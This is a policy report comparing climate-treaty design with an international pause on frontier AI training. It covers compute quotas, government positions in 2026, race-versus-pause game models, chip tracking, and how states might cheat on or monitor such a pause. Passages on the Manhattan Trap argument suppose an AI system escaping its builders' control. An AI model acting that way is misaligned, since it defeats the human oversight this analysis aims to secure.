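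This result assumes that a company's allocation stays fixed, but under the proposed formula it grows with the company's computing. A company at the benchmark would eventually get a free allowance for every unit it added, so it would have no reason to limit its computing. The scheme would reward companies for using less power per unit of computing without capping the total, much as China and India promised at Copenhagen to cut emissions per unit of economic output.

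### When one buyer collects the quotas

Neither proposal divides compute among states, as a treaty with tradable quotas would have to. Such a treaty would also lack a physical advantage of carbon trading. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for a long time. But the danger from AI may depend on how much compute goes into a single system.

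Suppose ten states each have a compute quota of one unit, and a training run becomes dangerous at five units. No state can reach five with its own quota, but a state that buys the quotas of four others can, even though the total is still ten and everyone has obeyed the rules. Trading makes this outcome more likely because quotas go to whoever will pay most, which may well be the developer planning the largest run. Regulators could lower the total to four units, but then each state would have only 0.4, and many harmless projects would have to stop.

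A limit on holdings would be more precise. If no state could hold more than four units, none could reach five by buying quotas. But two states could each do part of a system's training, or a developer could train a system this year and continue next year. The limit would therefore have to apply to all the compute that has gone into a system, including any earlier system it builds on. That limit would then be the main safeguard against a dangerous run, and trading would only decide who carries out the smaller ones.

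Saved quotas create a similar risk. A company that saves carbon allowances for five years and then uses them all has mostly just delayed its emissions. A state that saved one unit of compute a year for five years could use all five in one dangerous run, so unused compute quotas should expire.

A holding limit also makes quotas less useful as side payments. At a price of 30, a state that wanted all ten units would pay the other nine states 270. If it could hold only four, it would buy three and pay 90. Some states might not sell at all. The seller of a carbon allowance has little reason to care what the buyer does with it, but a state that sells compute quota to a military rival may help that rival overtake it.

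### Quotas for states that would never train

Most states have no company that could train frontier AI. A compute quota they could sell would give them a reason to join, but, as with Russia's surplus emissions allowances, they would give up nothing in return.

The Paris Agreement has the same problem, since it lets states trade emission cuts towards targets they set themselves. Fabre (2026), in *Beyond Current Initiatives*, illustrates it with two regions, Rich and Poor, which would each emit 750 billion tonnes without climate policy. Rich sets a target of 500, and Poor sets one of 1,000, which it will meet without effort. If they cannot trade, they emit 1,250 together. If Poor sells its unused 250 to Rich, Rich can also emit 750, and the total rises to 1,500.

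Fabre warns that some developing countries may already have chosen weak targets so they can sell more credits. Buyers may also cut their own emissions less. The EU plans to cut its emissions to 10 per cent of their 1990 level by 2040, but it can now use international credits to cover up to 5 per cent of the 1990 level. Its own emissions could therefore be 50 per cent higher than the target implies.

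One remedy that Fabre discusses is to let each state sell only a small amount, such as 1 or 5 per cent of its emissions. Another is for a group of states to agree on a joint target and trade only among themselves. For compute, negotiators could set the total on the assumption that someone will use every unit. If they judged that 10 units of training were acceptable worldwide, they could divide those 10 among all members, including those that would never train. The leading states would then have to buy part of what they use, and they might prefer a treaty that gave them all 10. Paying the other states in cash would avoid putting spare quota on the market, but legislators would have to approve the budget. Wara notes that even the indirect subsidy to China and India through offset credits was unpopular in rich countries.

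### Credits for training runs that never happen

A treaty could also copy offset credits by paying companies or states outside the cap not to train. The baseline would be the training they would otherwise have done, which nobody could observe. An inspector can at least measure how much HFC-23 a factory destroys, but a cancelled training run leaves nothing to measure. A developer could announce a huge run it never meant to carry out, or cancel one for lack of money, and claim credits either way.

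Past growth would be a poor guide to the baseline. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a company that now trains with 1 unit of compute would use 64 units in three years. If its compute would otherwise have doubled only once a year, it would have reached 8 units. If it stayed at 1 unit, the company would earn 63 credits for giving up 7 units, and if credits counted towards the cap, a buyer could use all 63 for training.

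Inspectors could more easily verify a physical step, such as putting AI chips into sealed storage. They would still have to judge whether the owner would have used those chips for frontier training. Owners might hand in chips they were about to replace anyway. If the payment exceeded the price of a chip, they could also profit by buying chips just to store them.

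## What the climate record predicts for limits on frontier AI

No international agreement limits how much compute anyone may use for training, through tradable quotas or any other means. Governments have issued several joint statements on AI safety, and the United States and China opened a dialogue on it in autumn 2026. Governments' positions are still clear enough to compare with the climate record.

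### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States rejects central international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said this to the UN Security Council in September 2025. President Trump took the same position in November 2026 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, China. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology "almost completely good". That September, he and the heads of six technology companies had signed a domestic accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves, and no court can enforce the accord.

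| Date (2026) | Agreement or statement | Participants | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the EU at launch | Mandatory testing, shared incident reports, possibly a new international institution |
| 25 September | US–China consensus | United States, China | Regular dialogue, a channel for AI incidents |
| 29 September | White House accord | US government, six companies | Internal controls, outside auditors |
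| 9 November | Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Cooperation on safe and secure AI |
| 19 November | Shenzhen understanding | United States, China | Human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the September talks the two countries' first AI dialogue, but Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), and China's foreign ministry scheduled the next round for November (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*).

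It is unclear whether that round took place as a separate meeting. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Trump's coming meeting with Xi Jinping as part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two presidents talked for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, and press accounts of the summit mention no other session.

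Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA notes that no written statement included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would also set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

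China sounds more willing to cooperate. Xi urged Trump to work with him to keep AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would help developing countries build their own AI. But China has not publicly offered to limit its own training.

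India has put access to AI first. At the AI summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, it stressed that developing countries should share in the technology, and more than 80 governments and organisations endorsed a voluntary declaration. Its national guidelines from November 2025 rely on existing laws instead of a new AI law.

News reports disagree about how many countries signed the September call. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), from the Finnish president's office, counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission, so 20 countries and the EU supported the call. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026)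 reported 22 countries, probably because it counted leaders.

The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

### Compute as a rough measure of unequal cost

No government has published an estimate of what a pause would cost it, so this report uses the distribution of compute as a rough measure. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated that in March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their database of large AI systems, China about 15 per cent and the rest of the world about 10 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of global capacity, and both countries have built a great deal since.

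If the cost of a pause were proportional to compute, the United States would bear about five times as much as China. But these compute shares are based on where the machines are, not who owns them. If an American company runs its chips in the Gulf, most of the income from them would go to the United States. Current compute also understates what a pause would cost a country that expects to catch up. China might value the systems it could train in five years far more than those it can train today.

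The shares are more useful for showing who could break an AI pause. The United States and China together had about 90 per cent of the recorded compute but produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide.

### What pause proposals offer reluctant states

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) describes a halt that could last for decades under a council led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need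 neither. The agreement would also restrict research that makes AI more capable.

Inspectors would have to supervise any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States could keep using existing AI systems.

Scher and colleagues expect most governments to join once they understand the danger. They would offer hesitant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and they mention economic sanctions in case these benefits are not enough. The coalition could also deny visas and chips to outsiders and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. By contrast, Nordhaus's climate club would have charged outsiders only a tariff.

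The proposal offers less to the United States, which would give up its technological lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the costs to industry and financial markets and the risk that inspections would expose secrets. In return, the United States would mainly get a lower risk of catastrophe. In the joining condition, the proposal therefore relies on a very high b, the value of each additional restraint, because no side payment could match what the United States would give up.

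*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals published since 2023. It lists incentives as one of five processes that an agreement needs, along with scientific consensus, standards, auditing and verification. Under the treaty it proposes, a network of national safety institutes would audit development above a compute threshold and could pause it if the risks were unacceptable. A reluctant state may accept this more easily because it would bear most of the cost of a pause only if auditors found a serious danger. But a state that joins for this reason may leave the treaty once auditors find such a danger.

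### The leader will want its rival bound in the same period

In 1997 the US Senate opposed binding limits for rich countries unless developing countries accepted commitments in the same period. If that precedent holds, the United States would refuse to join an AI pause that did not bind China from the start.

The evidence so far supports this prediction. Trump presented the planned guardrails as something for "the two of us". Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei of Anthropic as writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Scher and colleagues put that lead at around six months in 2025 and estimated that, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about that time.

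The prediction could fail because the United States can try to limit China's AI development without limiting its own. It could not stop China from burning coal, but it can restrict exports of the chips that Chinese companies want. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chip sales and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If such rules slowed China enough, American leaders would have less reason to offer a joint limit.

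They might also never be satisfied with their lead. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should get further ahead to feel comfortable slowing down, but none of them could say how far would be enough. Qian argues that many Americans see China as catching up even though Chinese models have consistently trailed in evaluations. A demand for a bigger lead could block any limit, much as some senators used the demand for Chinese commitments to oppose any climate treaty.

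A few American politicians would restrict AI without waiting for China. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, said in November that Congress should urgently pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Her position resembles that of the senators who wanted a climate treaty in 1997, who were too few to get one ratified.

### Trailing states will ask for an exemption or room to grow

Developing countries won an exemption in Berlin because rich states had caused most past emissions and poor ones still had to grow. States behind in AI can similarly argue that they did not build the dangerous systems and that a worldwide halt would leave them permanently behind.

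Some of this already appears in official texts, though governments so far ask for access more than for exemptions. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the signatories of the September call want countries in all regions to have scientific expertise and trusted testing facilities, so that safety measures do not widen the gap in who benefits. China's proposed organisation and India's emphasis on access suggest the same priority.

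A uniform ceiling would give most countries room to grow without any exemption. Under the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a country whose largest run had used 10²³ could still train with ten times as much compute. But Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for its R1 model, four times their limit. China would have to give up training runs of a size its companies have already carried out, and its government would probably demand a higher ceiling.

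The other parties have a much stronger reason to refuse exemptions than they had in Berlin. A developing country's emissions add to a global total, so an exemption weakens a climate treaty but does not make it useless. One exempt country with enough chips could train a dangerous system by itself and defeat the purpose of an AI pause. Negotiators could safely exempt Nepal, which could not train such a system, but not China. The countries with the best prospects of catching up would therefore find it hardest to get an exemption. They may instead ask for access to powerful systems that others have trained.

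### Indispensable states will name a price

After the American refusal, Kyoto could not take effect without Russia, which used this position to get extra forest credits and probably better terms on trade. An AI pause would need China because it has the second-largest supply of compute. A few smaller states also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory used with them. Inspectors would need these governments' help to track every new AI chip.

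China has not publicly said what it would want in return for accepting a limit on AI. The September consensus that opened the AI dialogue also included a $30 billion tariff-reduction arrangement and a trade council, but nothing shows that one was exchanged for the other. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the consultant George Chen suggested that the two sides might start with easier subjects such as farm trade to build trust, and leave AI and chips for later.

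Advanced chips would be an obvious request for China to make, but they are also the hardest concession for the United States, because China could use them to race if the agreement collapsed. Trump said after Shenzhen that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none. Bessent expected no change in policy and said that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy, because it wanted to build its own. If Chinese chips improve, American chips will also be worth less as a side payment.

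The smaller suppliers may get less for joining than Russia did. Russia could stay out of Kyoto without losing much, so other governments had to take its threat seriously. Taiwan relies on the United States for weapons, and ASML needs American components and customers, so the United States could probably pressure them instead of offering concessions. The Netherlands has signed both the September call and the Paris Call without any known concession in return, but neither statement requires it to give anything up, so it has not yet begun to bargain.

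Scher and colleagues suggest that states with particular leverage over AI development could join the council that governs their proposed agreement. A seat would be a small concession and could appeal to a government that wants influence more than money, though each additional member would slow decisions.

### Losers will claim compensation and receive procedure

Oil exporters asked for a fund to cover their lost income but got reports, forums and a committee of experts. In an AI pause, countries that sell chips, chipmaking machines or electricity for data centres would have a similar claim. Taiwan and South Korea would lose orders, and Gulf states that have spent heavily on data centres would have less use for them.

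There is little evidence yet, because no agreement has caused anyone to lose a sale. American policy may provide an early case. After his trip to Asia, Trump said he would penalise American companies that built data centres abroad. KJZZ gives no details, but such a rule could take investment from the United Arab Emirates without any treaty, much as rich countries' fuel taxes can reduce Saudi oil income. The announcement included no public offer of compensation.

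The September call contains the kind of provision that oil exporters usually received. Its signatories want to share expertise and set up a common system for reporting incidents, and they ask UN members to "explore" an institution, but these terms would not require anyone to pay anyone else.

Chip-producing states may find it easier to get compensation than the oil exporters did, because an AI pause would need their cooperation. Saudi Arabia could obstruct the climate talks, but Europe did not need its cooperation to burn less oil. An AI pause would depend on sales records from the companies that lost business. If Taiwan or South Korea refused to open those records, other members would have a strong reason to compensate that country. Its losses would also be easier to estimate than OPEC's, since a chipmaker has order books and a small number of large customers. These differences weaken the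 case for the prediction, which fits the Gulf states better than the chip producers.

### Wide membership will come with shallow terms

The Paris Agreement attracted nearly every country by letting each set its own target. Statements on AI have followed a similar pattern. At Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU acknowledged the risks of frontier AI. In 2026, the New Delhi declaration attracted many more supporters with voluntary terms.

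The organisers of the September call also kept their demands modest to attract more countries. InfoCom reports that they deliberately did not ask for a slowdown or a pause. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he hoped the United States and China would eventually sign. He preferred a new UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency but left the form open so that countries suspicious of the UN would not stay away. Hindustan Times notes that the call is not binding and does not specify the capability thresholds at which governments should meet.

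Modest terms have not guaranteed wide membership. The United States and Britain refused to sign a general statement at a summit in Paris in February 2025. In November 2026 only six countries signed the Paris Call: France, Canada, the Netherlands, Norway, Finland and Bahrain. They said no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks alone, according to the text published by the Dutch government, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined them, but neither the United States nor China did.

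These texts support the prediction about shallow terms but not the one about wide membership. Governments may also need wide membership less than they do in climate policy. Limiting carbon dioxide requires action from dozens of large emitters, whereas the United States and China could together halt most frontier training. They may therefore prefer a strict agreement with few members, and leave statements of principle to larger groups.

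### A race or a problem of trust

A state that breaks a climate agreement saves money, and the harm it causes spreads over the whole world. Breaking an AI pause may gain a state something much larger, such as military superiority over its rivals, but the state may also lose control of what it builds and ruin itself. In a simple game, whether a government keeps to a pause depends heavily on which of these outcomes it expects.

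Two states each choose to pause or race. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| This state's choice | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if winning alone brings power | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if winning alone is dangerous | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone yields 4, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 when the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 when the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it resembles free riding on a climate treaty. Only payments, penalties or a credible threat to resume racing can sustain a pause.

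If racing alone yields only 2, a state does better by pausing when its rival pauses, but still does better by racing when its rival races. In this trust dilemma, each state wants a joint pause but needs to be confident that the other will keep to it.

The necessary confidence can be calculated. Let p be the probability that the rival pauses and x the payoff from racing alone. Pausing yields 3p on average, and racing yields xp + (1 − p). Pausing is better when

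p > 1 / (4 − x)

| Payoff from racing alone (x) | Required probability that the rival pauses |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 33% |
| 2 | More than 50% |
| 2.5 | More than 67% |
| 3 or more | No probability is high enough |

Inspections can raise p, but they solve the problem only if x is below 3. Above that level, a state would race even if it were certain its rival had stopped.

x depends on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent. Suppose a state that races alone has a 90 per cent chance of a success worth 4 and a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Racing is then worth less than a joint pause if the disaster is worth less than −6. If the disaster is worth −16, racing is worth 2. A government could therefore think success nine times as likely as disaster and still prefer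 a joint pause. If it put the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, it would prefer the pause only if the disaster were worth less than −96.

### The argument of "The Manhattan Trap"

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend these assumptions. They argue that anyone who accepts them should reject the race, for three reasons:

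1. A rival that expects to lose its ability to deter attack, including its nuclear deterrent, may attack first. It could sabotage or bomb data centres and chip factories before the system is ready, in the hope of keeping the war limited.
2. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control. Capabilities would have to grow very quickly to give a decisive advantage, and rapid growth also makes control hardest. A race leaves less time for safety work.
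3. Even a fully controlled system would give a few people enormous power at home, which could end liberal democracy in the country that won.

A state would have to avoid all three dangers to benefit from winning the race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to do so. They think inspectors could verify restraint because a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy.

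Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose case for racing they were answering, had reached the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a treaty would be extremely unstable in a close race, because a few months' head start could be decisive and each side would fear that the other was about to break out. In the game, his argument implies that p would stay low even if both governments were sincere. Inspectors would have to detect a violation before the violator gained an unbeatable lead.

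Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they treat that threat as a deterrent. If every state knows that others could disable its project, perhaps none will try for a monopoly, even without a treaty. The threat of sabotage can thus support an agreement or replace one. But deterrence would fail if a state could hide its project or protect it well enough.

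The assumptions also limit where the argument applies. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that other states could keep up if AI spreads gradually through the economy, in which case no one would gain a decisive advantage. They also note that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. For a government with that aim, an AI pause mostly means losing income and influence, so the first version of the game fits better. Their claim that inspectors could identify a dangerous project is also weaker if companies use the same chips and data centres for frontier training and ordinary services.

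American officials seem to hold both views. Trump said in November that the technology "may be too super" and promised joint guardrails. Bessent said the same day that the best defence against dangerous Chinese systems was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A government that fears both its own systems and its rival's may agree to share warnings while continuing to race, which is roughly what the two countries did in 2026.

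The predictions about payment depend most on which game governments think they are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, China or another indispensable state could demand a large payment, since it would give up a real gain by pausing. In a trust dilemma, it would want the pause for its own safety, so its threat to race would be less believable. In either game, states would probably demand that both sides be bound at the same time, because a state that pauses alone gets a payoff of 0.

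### How many members an agreement needs

A pause between the United States and China would cover most of the compute with only two members. If either left, the other would almost certainly resume training, so neither could expect to break its promise and still benefit from the other's restraint. K, the restraint in the joining condition that depends on one state's membership, would then include the rival's entire pause. Each would also have a veto, as Russia did over Kyoto, and no third state could replace one that refused to join.

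The advantage of a small group would be temporary. Scher and colleagues estimate that if nobody enforced the halt on other countries, the next closest developer would catch up with the United States and China in a couple of years. Better algorithms would also let countries reach a given capability with less compute, so more of them could become dangerous outsiders. The two leaders could begin alone, but they would soon have to bring in the chip suppliers and then any other state able to assemble a large data centre. Those states could demand more once they knew the pause depended on them.

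## Clean energy became cheaper while an AI pause may become dearer

The joining condition treats a state's cost as fixed, but costs can change over years of negotiation. An emissions limit that a government found too expensive in 1997 cost much less to meet by 2025 because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries had become far cheaper. The cost of an AI pause may instead rise, which would make an agreement harder to reach the longer governments wait.

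### How clean energy became cheap

Economists describe the fall in costs with a learning curve, on which the cost of a product drops by a fixed share each time its total output to date doubles:

C = C₀ × (1 − r)ⁿ

C₀ is the initial cost, r is the share by which the cost falls with each doubling, and n is the number of doublings. If r is 20 per cent, the cost falls to 80 per cent of its initial level after one doubling, 64 per cent after two and about 11 per cent after ten.

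The table's figures come from *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the International Renewable Energy Agency's latest annual cost report. The electricity costs include building, financing and running a new plant.

| Technology | Average cost in 2025 | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | $44 per megawatt hour | −89% |
| Onshore wind | $33 per megawatt hour | −71% |
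| Offshore wind | $78 per megawatt hour | −63% |
| Large four-hour batteries | $140 per kilowatt hour of storage | about −95% |
| Hydropower | $62 per megawatt hour | +41% |

The world's solar capacity doubled almost six times over these years, so solar power became about 30 per cent cheaper with each doubling. Experience was only part of the reason for this fall. Panel prices fell by about two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese companies built so many factories that they had to sell at close to the cost of production. Dardour and colleagues expect costs to fall more slowly from now on, with installing solar becoming about 40 per cent cheaper by 2035 and installing onshore wind 20 per cent cheaper.

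*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), by Rupert Way and colleagues, found that solar, wind and batteries had become roughly 10 per cent cheaper each year for several decades, while fossil fuels cost about as much as they had 140 years earlier, after inflation. The paper projected that a fast switch to clean energy would save trillions of dollars, even without counting the climate damage it prevented.

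Falling costs can lead states to cut emissions without a treaty. In the example of states A, B and C, a cut was worth 4 to the state making it and cost A 3, B 6 and C 9. If costs fall by 20 per cent with each doubling, B's cost drops below 4 after two doublings and C's after four. All three states then cut for their own benefit, and C no longer needs a payment. States that act early also make cuts cheaper for those that wait, so free riders may eventually cut emissions too, without pressure.

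China refused any binding target under Kyoto, but its factories now make most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so limits on emissions elsewhere bring it customers. In 2025 it built almost two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity and three-quarters of the new wind capacity. According to North American Clean Energy's *USD 480 Billion Fossil-Fuel Costs Avoided by Renewable Energy Boom in 2025*, renewable power saved China $177 billion in fossil fuel purchases that year, compared with $35 billion for the United States and $18 billion for India. China still gets more of its electricity from coal than from renewables, so its interests remain mixed.

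The United States left the Paris Agreement even though clean technology had become cheap. It is the world's largest producer of oil and gas, and electricity from a new gas plant there cost around $53 per megawatt hour in 2025, more than onshore wind at $40 but less than solar at $62. Many of the panels and batteries it would need come from companies in a rival state. The average cost of clean energy fell, but these differences between countries remained.

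### Why a year's delay may cost more each year

The income that a state would give up by joining a pause may be growing fast. If a year of AI progress is worth V today and its value grows at a rate g, a one-year delay that begins t years from now costs

V × (1 + g)ᵗ

If the value doubles every year, a delay that begins three years later costs eight times as much. If it grows by 50 per cent a year, the delay costs 3.4 times as much.

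The available figures suggest that AI companies' revenue and investment are growing rapidly, though the revenue figures are unaudited. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue, roughly the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve, at more than $20 billion in 2025. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in late September 2026 (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

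For comparison, the market for chlorofluorocarbons was worth about $10 billion when governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, according to a speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty.

Revenue and investment are only rough measures of the cost of a pause. Revenue includes income from existing systems, which a pause on training would not stop, and leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay. Money that companies have already spent on data centres is gone with or without a pause, so it should not affect the decision. In practice it will, because investors who expect to lose money will oppose a pause. *Who Can Say No?* argues that companies that commit capital years ahead are betting on speed and cannot then slow down.

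*Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026), a blog post by an investor, tries to calculate the loss. It assumes that an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028, and that moderate regulation afterwards halves the rate of progress.

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | AI revenue with a pause |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion |
| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
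| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion |
| 2031 | $6.01 trillion | $2.29 trillion |

The lost revenue grows from about $0.6 trillion in 2028 to $3.7 trillion in 2031, even though the pause ends after 2029. Much of the loss therefore comes from slower progress after the pause. The length of the pause matters little to investors in this model. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, immediately falls by 27.5 per cent for a one-year pause and by 29.6 per cent for a four-year pause.

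These forecasts make the extreme assumption that, without a pause, the economy will be growing by 30 per cent a year by 2040 and AI revenue will reach $200 trillion, far more than the whole world produces today. A reader of *Financial costs of an AI pause* also objected that it seemed to confuse the stock market with the economy, since investors who leave AI companies put their money into something else. The model partly reflects this, as shares in companies outside the AI industry fall by 12 per cent at first but are down by less than 1 per cent after a year.

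Resistance could grow even if these forecasts are far too high. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects the most visible costs of restraint to rise as companies, armies and households come to depend on AI. He thinks the danger would probably outweigh these costs, but a government would still have to persuade people who notice the costs before the danger.

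### How efficiency gains weaken a compute cap

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues proposed would therefore allow more capable systems every year. The table shows how far regulators would have to lower the ceiling to keep it as strict as at the start.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
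|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 10²² | 10²¹ |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

If regulators leave the ceiling alone, the pause costs companies less each year but also prevents less. If they lower it, they have to inspect smaller data centres belonging to more owners. The efficiency estimates come from years in which companies could experiment freely, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause. Barnett expects any restraint lasting more than a few months to require some limits on AI research. Inspectors might have to keep track of researchers and interview them regularly, which would add to the cost.

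Barnett thinks compute limits would probably stop working if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous system. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more optimistic about tracking chips. It acknowledges that people who needed fewer chips could more easily get them outside an agreement, but finds no particular data centre size at which tracking fails. Its argument relies on the small number of factories that make advanced chips, so it applies best to new chips. Chips already sold are harder to find, and their number grows with every year of delay.

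Policing would cost much more if a company trained a dangerous system before the pause began. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier system but only a few to run it. Nobody can reliably prove that a company has deleted every copy, so inspectors would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training, down to very small groups of chips.

Policing could also become more expensive during the pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop advancing, but their stocks of chips keep growing. If the follower cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Two years later it would need less than 6, because it would have more compute. The leader would then have less time to discover the violation and respond, so it would have to monitor more closely.

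In Gan's example, the agreement can last until the follower is able to catch up in less than about 6.9 months. After that, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

| Assumption | Cooperation can last until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

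Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. A follower with as much compute as the leader, for example, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. But a growing stock of chips would shorten the warning time under many other assumptions. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that existing systems already help researchers build their successors. A pause that starts when AI is more capable would therefore leave a violator with less work to do.

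### Whether the benefits keep pace

A pause that costs more may still be as worthwhile as before, because the danger it avoids may have grown too. Suppose a year of AI development is worth 1 and carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost 1,000, so the expected loss is also 1. If the value of a year's development and the chance of disaster both rise eightfold over three years, a one-year pause will then cost 8 and avoid an expected loss of 8.

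The danger could even grow faster than the value. In Gan's scenario of 18 months of development without a pause, three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months, though this too is an assumption. Governments may still give more weight to the cost of a pause, because they can see companies' revenue, while experts disagree widely about the chance of disaster.

A pause limited to training would also cost much less than one that switched AI off. Companies could keep selling existing systems and find new uses for them. The first option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause that regulators could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. IFP argues that its version of pacing, which would shift resources away from risky research, need not slow innovation overall. The saving depends on how valuable existing systems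 remain. In the investor's model, the S&P 500 still falls by 22 per cent if most of AI's near-term value comes from existing systems.

The United States may lose less power from a pause than its politicians fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American systems. If American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy. Gan finds that a follower six months behind would need a year to catch a leader that stopped completely, twice as long as Scher and colleagues estimated. ChinaTalk's and Gan's results both depend on how much Chinese progress comes from copying, which outsiders can only estimate.

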